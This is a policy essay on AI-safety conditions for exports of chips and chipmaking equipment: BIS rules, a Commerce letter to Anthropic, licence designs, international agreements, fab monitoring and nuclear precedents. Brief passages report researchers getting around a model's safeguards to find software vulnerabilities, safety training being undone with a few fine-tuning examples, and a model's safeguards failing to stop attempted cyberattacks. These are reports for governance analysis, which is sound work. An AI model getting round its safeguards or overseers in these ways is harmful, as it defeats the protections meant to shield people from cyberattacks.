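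The January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips shows how detailed BIS's conditions can be. To have an application for China considered case by case, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American users. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as described. The buyer must secure its facility and screen the customers who use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. The rule does not require anyone to check the AI models that run on the chips.

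A draft rule from February 2026 would have covered chip exports worldwide. Foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed their governments to give Washington assurances, and installations of up to 200,000 chips could have required visits from US officials, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters. Tom's Hardware reported that the largest buyers would also have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

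Under a draft Commerce Department rule, buyers could have qualified for an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster. Because training a large model takes many linked chips, this would have restricted AI development without requiring anyone to judge a safety test. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason (Freifeld, 2026, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

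### The Anthropic letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer. Letters of this kind had also stopped some equipment shipments to Hua Hong. This one required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

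Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

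The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes giving government evaluators early access to some models to test before release.

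This is the closest precedent for a development condition. The government withheld permission, Anthropic changed its safeguards and made promises, and the government then restored permission while threatening to withdraw it again. But Anthropic could fix the model in less than three weeks because it had made the model, whereas a fab does not control the models that run on its chips.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. BIS had taken the view in three published opinions that remote access to software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict foreigners from every country. A *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The doubt about remote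 access would not arise with a spare part for a lithography machine, which is plainly an export when it crosses a border.

The lack of standards would be just as serious a problem for equipment. The department published no test that the models had to pass, and the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A fab that invests for ten or more years could not plan around a condition without published standards.

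### The bills of 2026

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt work on new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed certain safeguards. It would also ban exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Those laws would have to provide for government approval of AI products before release, protect workers and the environment, and prevent public subsidies for new data centres. A country that tested AI strictly could therefore still be denied the hardware if it subsidised a new data centre.

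The bill's definition of hardware covers semiconductors and "products containing integrated circuits", which includes lithography machines. But the ban applies only to hardware for use in an AI data centre or otherwise in training or deploying AI models at scale. A lithography machine is used in a fab to make chips, not to train or run models, so the ban almost certainly does not cover it.

This leaves a large gap, because a country without the required laws could not import American AI chips but could import American machines to make its own chips. Congress could close the gap by adding the production of AI chips to the banned uses. It would also need to set out how the department should decide whether a country's laws are comparable, which the bill does not do.

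Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill in September. It would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, lists export controls among the policies the United States should pursue to stop such systems from being developed anywhere. The summary does not mention chipmaking equipment or set out any licence terms. If the bill passed, though, BIS could more easily argue that a development condition served US foreign policy.

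Neither bill is law. The MATCH Act has the opposite gap, because it covers chipmaking machines but contains no AI safety condition.

### Looser rules for safer products

The two bills would use export bans, while rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes relaxing the rules for sellers that make their products harder to misuse. Under the diffusion framework, a company in a middle-tier country could import about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year, or their equivalent, without a licence. The proposal would cut this limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but let buyers keep the old limit for chips with approved security features.

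To be approved, a chip would have to resist tampering and either let the exporter verify its location or become much less useful for prohibited work. The manufacturer would have to prove this to BIS, which lacks the staff to test every design. BIS used this approach in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it strongly enough. Large cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

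The November 2026 rule removed several exceptions that the diffusion framework had created, so the proposal would probably need a new legal basis. It would also be hard to apply to the machines themselves, because a lithography machine can count wafers but cannot easily detect whether the pattern it prints is for an AI processor or a games console.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as adequate testing for a safety-conditioned licence. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a US agency, established by law, to review the security of AI models, with its own emergency powers and a route to mutual recognition with allies. The agency could set the standard that export licences refer to. The Dutch and American governments could then accept the same test results, so a developer would not have to satisfy each one separately.

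### A constructed licence for servicing

Suppose a Malaysian fab uses Dutch immersion lithography machines to make 600,000 AI processors a year. The toolmaker applies for a two-year licence to supply the spare parts, software updates and technical data it needs to service the machines. Suppose also that Dutch law allows AI safety conditions in export licences, and that every item in the application needs a licence.

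The Dutch government grants the licence on the following terms.

| Who promises | What they promise | Evidence | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | To supply only the machines named in the licence | Serial numbers and service logs | Dutch customs | A fine or loss of the licence |
| Fab | To make AI processors only for approved designers | Wafer counts, orders and shipping records | An independent auditor | No upgrades, then no spare parts |
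| Chip designer | To sell only to approved data centres | Sales records for each chip | The same auditor | The fab stops taking its orders |
| Data-centre operator | To report every training run above 10²⁶ operations | Computing logs and customer records | A Malaysian regulator | It receives no more chips |
| AI developer | To let outsiders test the model before release and to fix serious dangers | Test results and a record of the fixes | A government AI institute | It loses access to the data centre |
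| Malaysian government | To admit inspectors and enforce these terms | Its laws and inspection records | The Dutch government | Shorter licences in future |

Government institutes can already do some of the testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 one week after its release in July 2026. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. A licence would need to specify what happens after such a result, because a test alone does not stop a release.

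Now suppose a developer uses the chips to train a large model in the second year, skips the outside test and publishes the weights. The data centre reports the training run, but the regulator learns about the missing test only after the release. The Dutch government could then stop the supply of spare parts. The fab would slow down over the following months as its machines wore out, but anyone could already have copied the model.

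Punishing the fab would also be unfair if it had kept its own promise. Its other customers would lose chips, while the developer would barely be affected. Under a better licence, the fab would have 30 days to stop making chips for the data centre involved, and would lose servicing only if it refused.

Even a fair licence would make the fab look for other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare controls on AI to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries access to GPS, and that was enough to persuade even its European allies to build their own system. The Malaysian fab cannot replace its lithography machines so easily, but it could start buying Chinese etching and cleaning machines to reduce its dependence.

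### The fab does not control the developer

The licence's main weakness is the number of companies between the fab and the AI developer. The fab sells chips to a designer, whose customers put them in servers and rent them to developers the fab's operator may not know.

A small leak could defeat the purpose. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and developers use 40% of that capacity. Over 90 days, one chip would perform about 3 × 10²¹ operations:

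10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

A developer could therefore complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations with about 5% of the fab's annual output. The fab could honour its agreement for 95% of its chips and still enable the kind of project the licence was meant to control. The threshold will also go out of date as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

#### Screening customers

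Governments could require each company in the supply chain to check the next one. US rules already require fabs to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre processor unless an approved designer ordered it or the fab can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

The same BIS rule extends screening to data centres by requiring a licence for large-scale computing services to Chinese companies. The limit is equal to about 760 H100s and applies to linked data centres combined, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading the work across connected sites. A licensing authority could use a similar limit to identify the developers whose models need testing.

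Screening is much better at identifying customers than at showing how carefully they work, but it can still fail to identify them. Even TSMC made dies that ended up with Huawei, and a small fab with fewer compliance staff would probably do worse.

The data-centre operator is best placed to check the developer, because it can see large training runs and cut off access while they are under way. The fab's most useful promise would be to make AI chips only for designers that sell to approved operators. A developer that broke the conditions would then first lose its computing power, and the fab would be responsible only if it kept supplying an operator that had lost its approval.

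#### Safeguards in the chips

A condition could also require the fab to build safeguards into every AI chip it makes. One fairly simple safeguard is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can be no more than 400 km away. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but then it would stop answering, which would alert investigators.

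Location checks only help with diversion. A designer could restrict how developers use chips by making the chips slow down unless they receive a new digital permit every few weeks, or by limiting how quickly they exchange data with other chips. Gomes describes a more ambitious system in which chips produce verifiable records of large training runs and restrict the computing power available to runs without those records. The AI institute could withhold a permit for a large run until it approves the developer's test plan.

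Before making a new chip, the fab could do part of the checking by comparing the designer's layout file with the version the authorities had approved. That would confirm that the silicon contained the safeguard, but not that the safeguard would keep working. The designer could still change the software that controls it, and a determined government might remove the safeguard. The rebuilding.tech proposal therefore advises against relying on such features in exports to China or Russia.

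These safeguards would also miss some dangerous changes to finished models. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten carefully chosen examples, for less than $0.20. A limit designed to catch a training run on 32,000 chips would not detect this, so before releasing a model's weights, the developer would need to show that its safeguards could survive such changes. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that current techniques for preventing this kind of tampering are inadequate.

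## Equipment supply in proposed international AI agreements

A licence for one fab gives a supplier government little control over the AI developers who eventually use its chips. Under an international agreement, each member state would regulate the developers on its own territory, and members would refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to states that failed to do so. Researchers have published several designs for such an agreement since 2024, but no government has adopted one.

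### What states would promise and what they could lose

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from two nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety and security standards for the most advanced AI and check whether states enforced them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would stop exporting large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could start buying again.

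The agreement would also cover the very advanced equipment needed to make those chips. Otherwise a state that lost access to chips could import the equipment and make its own. But Belfield's case for using chips as leverage depends on chips going out of date quickly. Chipmaking machines last much longer, so a refusal to sell them would hurt the buyer more slowly.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) also proposes rewarding members with a share of the benefits of advanced AI, especially poorer members. Members would regulate their most advanced AI and coordinate export controls so that non-members could not undercut them. The controls might at first resemble CoCom, the Western export-control committee of the Cold War. International experts would inspect members, members would review each other, and the most powerful states would also use their own intelligence services. Members could expel a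 state that broke the rules, which would cut it off from advanced AI hardware and software.

The shared benefits could include cheap access to AI models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed programme would let a state leave and keep the shared assets. Chipmaking machines would be especially risky to share because a state that left could keep making chips with them, whereas members could stop sending it cash or shut off its access to a model.

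The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would postpone AI that is much smarter than people until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially hold the only two seats on its Executive Council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor their use. A technical body would track every new AI chip from the fab to the data centre, and any fab it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

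The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, subject to tracking, but every sale of equipment for making them, from lithography to packaging, would need the consensus of the Executive Council. The council would consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues are especially worried that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw, so the council could also cap annual chip production to ensure that no member had much spare capacity when it left. Non-members would face a presumption of denial for both chips and equipment.

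The draft agreement's rule on equipment covers sales within a country as well as between countries. The United States could stop the Chinese toolmaker Naura from selling SMIC an etching machine for AI chips, and China could stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to an American fab. The Netherlands, which now decides on ASML's exports, would have no vote unless the two countries gave it a seat. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips, which would slow ASML as well as its Chinese competitors.

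*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes an international register of critical equipment with three tiers. The first includes EUV machines, their optics and lasers, chip-design software and advanced inspection tools. The second covers parts and supplies such as masks, gases and photoresists, and the third covers advanced packaging equipment. Companies would declare their transfers, and an international body would inspect suppliers and fabs. Violators could lose future access to everything on the register. Withholding second-tier supplies may be the quickest way for the body to apply pressure, because a fab that owns all its machines still has to keep buying gases and photoresists.

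*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also describes a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. The moratorium would not require anyone to judge how developers used the chips, and rival states could confirm for themselves that production had stopped. The economic cost would be high if it closed whole fabs, because many of them also make processors for phones and laptops.

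| Proposal | What states would promise | Who would check | What states could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | To regulate the most advanced AI and track chips | An International AI Agency | Advanced AI chips and the machines to make them |
| O'Keefe | To regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and coordinate controls | International experts, other members and national intelligence services | Advanced AI hardware and software |
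| Scher and colleagues | To limit AI training and some research, and declare their chips | A technical body under a US-Chinese council, and each country's own intelligence services | Chips and machines, with sanctions or disruption for states that pursue superintelligence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | To limit large training runs, register equipment and keep to production quotas | An international inspection body and national regulators | Future access to registered equipment and supplies |
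| Barnett and colleagues (moratorium) | To stop making new AI chips | Rival states | New AI chips, for members as well as outsiders |

Most research on proposed international AI agreements focuses on data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only two include export controls on fab equipment and three include fab inspections. None includes both, although the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for monitoring at fabs, which Koopmanschap and Barten count as production tracking.

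### Monitoring a fab

Fabs would be much easier for inspectors to find than data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making chips below 14 nm in 2023. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 or more H100 chips but might miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres.

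A fab for the best AI chips is too large and complex to build secretly today. This could change if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden data centres to become the bigger problem first, because they would still be smaller than any secret fab.

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each type of monitoring is. They see no technical obstacle to detecting new fabs or confirming that a fab has closed, which states can do with satellite images and electricity data. Inspecting working fabs and restricting their equipment would take significant effort. Confirming that new chips contain built-in safeguards is the least developed, since the safeguards lack working prototypes. Ansari, by contrast, considers equipment restrictions deployable now, citing the existing limits on EUV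 exports. Those limits show that a few suppliers can refuse to sell a machine, but tracking every important machine and part worldwide would be a much larger task.

Arms control offers some methods for verifying such agreements. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile plants for 13 years and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks would not work for AI chips, which fit in a pocket, so inspectors would have to track wafers inside the fab. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors the inside of nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

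Counting a fab's output is hard because fabs discard so many faulty dies. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 140 AI dies on each, and reports a yield of 35%. If the true yield is 37%, the fab could record 28,000 working dies a month as scrap and divert them, enough for 14,000 two-die chips. Inspectors could make this harder by testing samples of the rejected dies and watching the fab destroy the rest. They could also track high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since the diverted dies would be much less useful without it.

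Companies would worry that inspections could expose their trade secrets. Belfield notes that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for this reason in the 1990s. A chipmaker's methods are at least as valuable as a drug company's, and under an agreement between the United States and China, some inspectors might come from a rival country.

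### The nuclear suppliers' rule on inspections

The closest precedent for a safety condition on equipment comes from the nuclear trade. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At first the group generally required inspection only of what its members sold, so a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could import an inspected reactor while running others without inspection.

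In 1992 the group closed this gap by agreeing to export reactors, fuel and other major nuclear items only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities. The rule did not apply to the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Most other countries had already accepted full inspections by joining the treaty, so the rule mainly put pressure on the few that had not.

The results were mixed. Argentina and Brazil agreed to full inspections in 1991, a year after Germany, an important supplier to both, announced that it would require them for new contracts. But the two countries had also returned to civilian rule and ended their nuclear rivalry, which probably mattered more. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, even though by the late 2000s it was so short of uranium that its reactors ran far below capacity.

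In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the rule at the urging of the United States. In return, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors to inspectors. Russia had already stretched the rule in 2001, when it used a safety exception to send fuel to an Indian power plant over the objections of most other members. China has built reactors in Pakistan and says they fall under an agreement made before it joined the group.

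Full inspections could also fail. Iraq belonged to the NPT but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors largely missed the programme, which exposed weaknesses such as their inability to reliably detect undeclared sites and purchases from abroad, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The IAEA later gained broader powers in countries that agreed to them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Scher and colleagues fear that a chipmaking country could act similarly.

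Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A few governments could therefore enforce a condition on EUV machines without persuading dozens of others.

Other differences make the job harder. O'Keefe notes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment level, but cannot tell by examining a chip whether it helped train a dangerous model. Inspecting "all AI activities" would also mean entering every large data centre, including military ones and those whose chips were not made on imported machines.

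The biggest difference is that the nuclear rule exempted the United States, Russia, and China, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China above all. Supplier countries have never used such a rule to make a superpower accept inspections.

### When a state would keep its promises

A state has a reason to join if access to foreign machines is worth more to it than its promises cost. But it could also join and cheat. Suppose that a state caught cheating loses its access and gains nothing. A state that escapes detection keeps its access, avoids the cost of compliance and gets whatever advantage the forbidden AI work brings. Complying is then the better choice when:

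chance of detection × value of access > cost of compliance + chance of escaping detection × gain from cheating

Access to chipmaking equipment would give a state a reason to comply only if inspectors could catch violations, since otherwise the state could have the machines whether or not it complied. If inspectors caught every violation, access would only have to be worth more to the state than what it gave up by complying.

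The value of access to foreign machines depends on what a country could make without them. Suppose a country could make a million AI chips a year with foreign machines, and each chip is worth $20,000 more to it than it costs to produce. If the country has no machines of its own, access is worth $20 billion a year. If its own machines could make half the chips, access is worth $10 billion. Suppose also that compliance costs $4 billion a year and undetected cheating would gain the country $10 billion. The right side of the formula, which adds the compliance cost to the expected gain from undetected cheating, is then $7 billion if the chance of detection is 70% and $5 billion if it is 90%.

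| Share of the chips the country could make with its own machines | Value of access | Does it comply at 70% detection? | Does it comply at 90% detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | Yes ($14 billion against $7 billion) | Yes ($18 billion against $5 billion) |
| 25% | $15 billion | Yes ($10.5 billion against $7 billion) | Yes ($13.5 billion against $5 billion) |
| 50% | $10 billion | Break-even ($7 billion on each side) | Yes ($9 billion against $5 billion) |
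| 75% | $5 billion | No ($3.5 billion against $7 billion) | No ($4.5 billion against $5 billion) |

Better inspections can make up for some, but not all, of the lost leverage. Once the country can make three-quarters of the chips itself, even a 90% chance of detection is not enough.

The dollar figures are invented, and no government could reliably estimate the gain from cheating. A leader might value superintelligent AI more than any offer of machines if they believed it would decide the balance of power. But one who feared losing control of it might see little gain in building it secretly, and might even want the restrictions without an offer of machines.

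China would value access to some machines much more than others. Chinese toolmakers already sell many etching and cleaning machines at home, so offering foreign ones would win few concessions. EUV machines would be worth much more, as would parts and servicing for the immersion machines that Chinese fabs already run.

The delivery schedule also affects how much suppliers could withhold. If they delivered all 20 lithography machines in an order in the first year, they could then threaten to withhold only servicing and future orders. If they delivered five a year, they would still have 15 machines to withhold after the first year. Staged delivery would also give inspectors time to show whether they could do their job before the buyer had much new capacity.

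### Chinese views

Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to a few countries deciding who gets advanced technology. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, President Xi Jinping opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. He also opposed using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the AI supply chain. In 2021 China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

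Beijing could see a safety condition as containment with a better justification, because the United States restricted the machines for military reasons years before anyone offered to restore access in exchange for AI safety. Belfield's proposal would do little to reassure Beijing, since Belfield expects the International AI Agency to consist mainly of US allies and not to include China.

Belfield rightly replies that China is already cut off from the best chips, and that the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. But this is worth little if the United States can keep adding conditions. China would have more reason to believe the offer if the United States accepted the same inspections and an independent body decided who had passed.

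Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported making market access conditional on AI safety rules. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for shared limits on dangerous AI and for a country's access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit found that its rules met international standards. The statement did not propose that the current supplier countries run the system, and its signatories do not speak for the Chinese government. Still, China seems to object less to conditions in general than to conditions the United States sets for others.

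The draft by Scher and colleagues meets that objection better, because it would give China the same veto as the United States. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept the agreement.

### Whether suppliers could make a believable offer

The March version of the MATCH Act would have required officials to refuse applications to export the covered machines to China. If such a law took effect, American negotiators could not promise to supply those machines, only to ask Congress to change the law.

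If Congress required a policy of denial for equipment exports, it could write an exception into the law in advance. It did something similar in the Trade Act of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration but let the president waive the ban if doing so would promote freer emigration. A similar clause could permit exports to a country that had accepted specified AI inspections. Until then, a policy of denial might help negotiators by making the eventual concession more valuable, but it would also reduce that value by giving China more time and reason to build its own machines.

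China would also have to believe that the offer would last. In the first row of the table, access is worth $20 billion a year. If China thought there was only an even chance that the suppliers would keep their word, the expected value would fall to $10 billion, and at a 70% chance of detection China would have no clear reason to comply. This would weaken the bargain as much as if China could make half the chips with its own tools. China has some reason for doubt, since the United States abandoned its framework for AI chip exports within four months and extended the truce over the Affiliates Rule by only two months.

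The Netherlands and Japan would have to bind themselves as well. Their companies would lose sales if equipment were refused and gain sales if a deal were reached, but the US government might decide both. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members. For example, the supplier countries could agree that no single government could block deliveries to a buyer that had passed its inspections. The Dutch government already objects to American control over ASML's exports, so it would have good reason to ask for this.

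### Strengthening a rival

The main argument against trading access to equipment is that any deal that gives China better machines would also help it make chips for its armed forces. The terms of a deal can only partly reduce this risk. If inspectors found a violation in the second year, taking back the machines would be harder than stopping a shipment of chips.

The United States may not need an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that strong export controls and very strong protection against model theft might let it control the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. This is a reasonable alternative while the American lead is large, but it would not stop American companies from building dangerous systems, and it would become less effective as China made more of its own chips.

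Suppliers could reduce the risk by offering chips instead of machines. Scher and colleagues prefer this for members of an agreement because chips usually last only a few years. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with built-in monitoring, which could let buyers outside an agreement prove that they were using the chips as promised. These chips are not ready, and Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. Suppliers could offer servicing sooner, and they could withdraw it more easily than a machine. But China would probably promise much less for servicing of the machines it already has than it would for EUV machines.

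### If algorithms matter more than hardware

All these proposals assume that developers need a great deal of computing power to build dangerous AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability gains. If so, hardware may matter less. Scher and colleagues point out that developers trained many near-frontier models of 2025 with only slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴. An agreement that checked only training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Belfield describes as standard, would have missed it.

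Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in three years. A cheat would then have to divert only 0.2% of the output of a fab that makes 600,000 chips a year, down from about 5% today. Equipment controls take years to affect chip production, so the number of chips needed could fall faster than the controls reduce supply. Belfield concedes that large gains in algorithms would greatly weaken the case for a chip agreement.

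Progress in algorithms depends partly on computing power, because developers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and more chips let them run more. A country with few chips can copy published methods but will find it harder to discover new ones. Hardware controls may therefore do more to slow the leading developers than to stop others from matching what the leaders could do a few years earlier.

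Scher and colleagues would deal with this by also restricting research on algorithms, with interviews and whistleblower protections to help detect violations. Compliance would be much harder to check than a fab's output, because researchers can carry an idea across a border without any equipment. The restrictions would also make the agreement a greater burden for every member, so supplier states would have to offer more in return while algorithmic progress was reducing the value of their machines.
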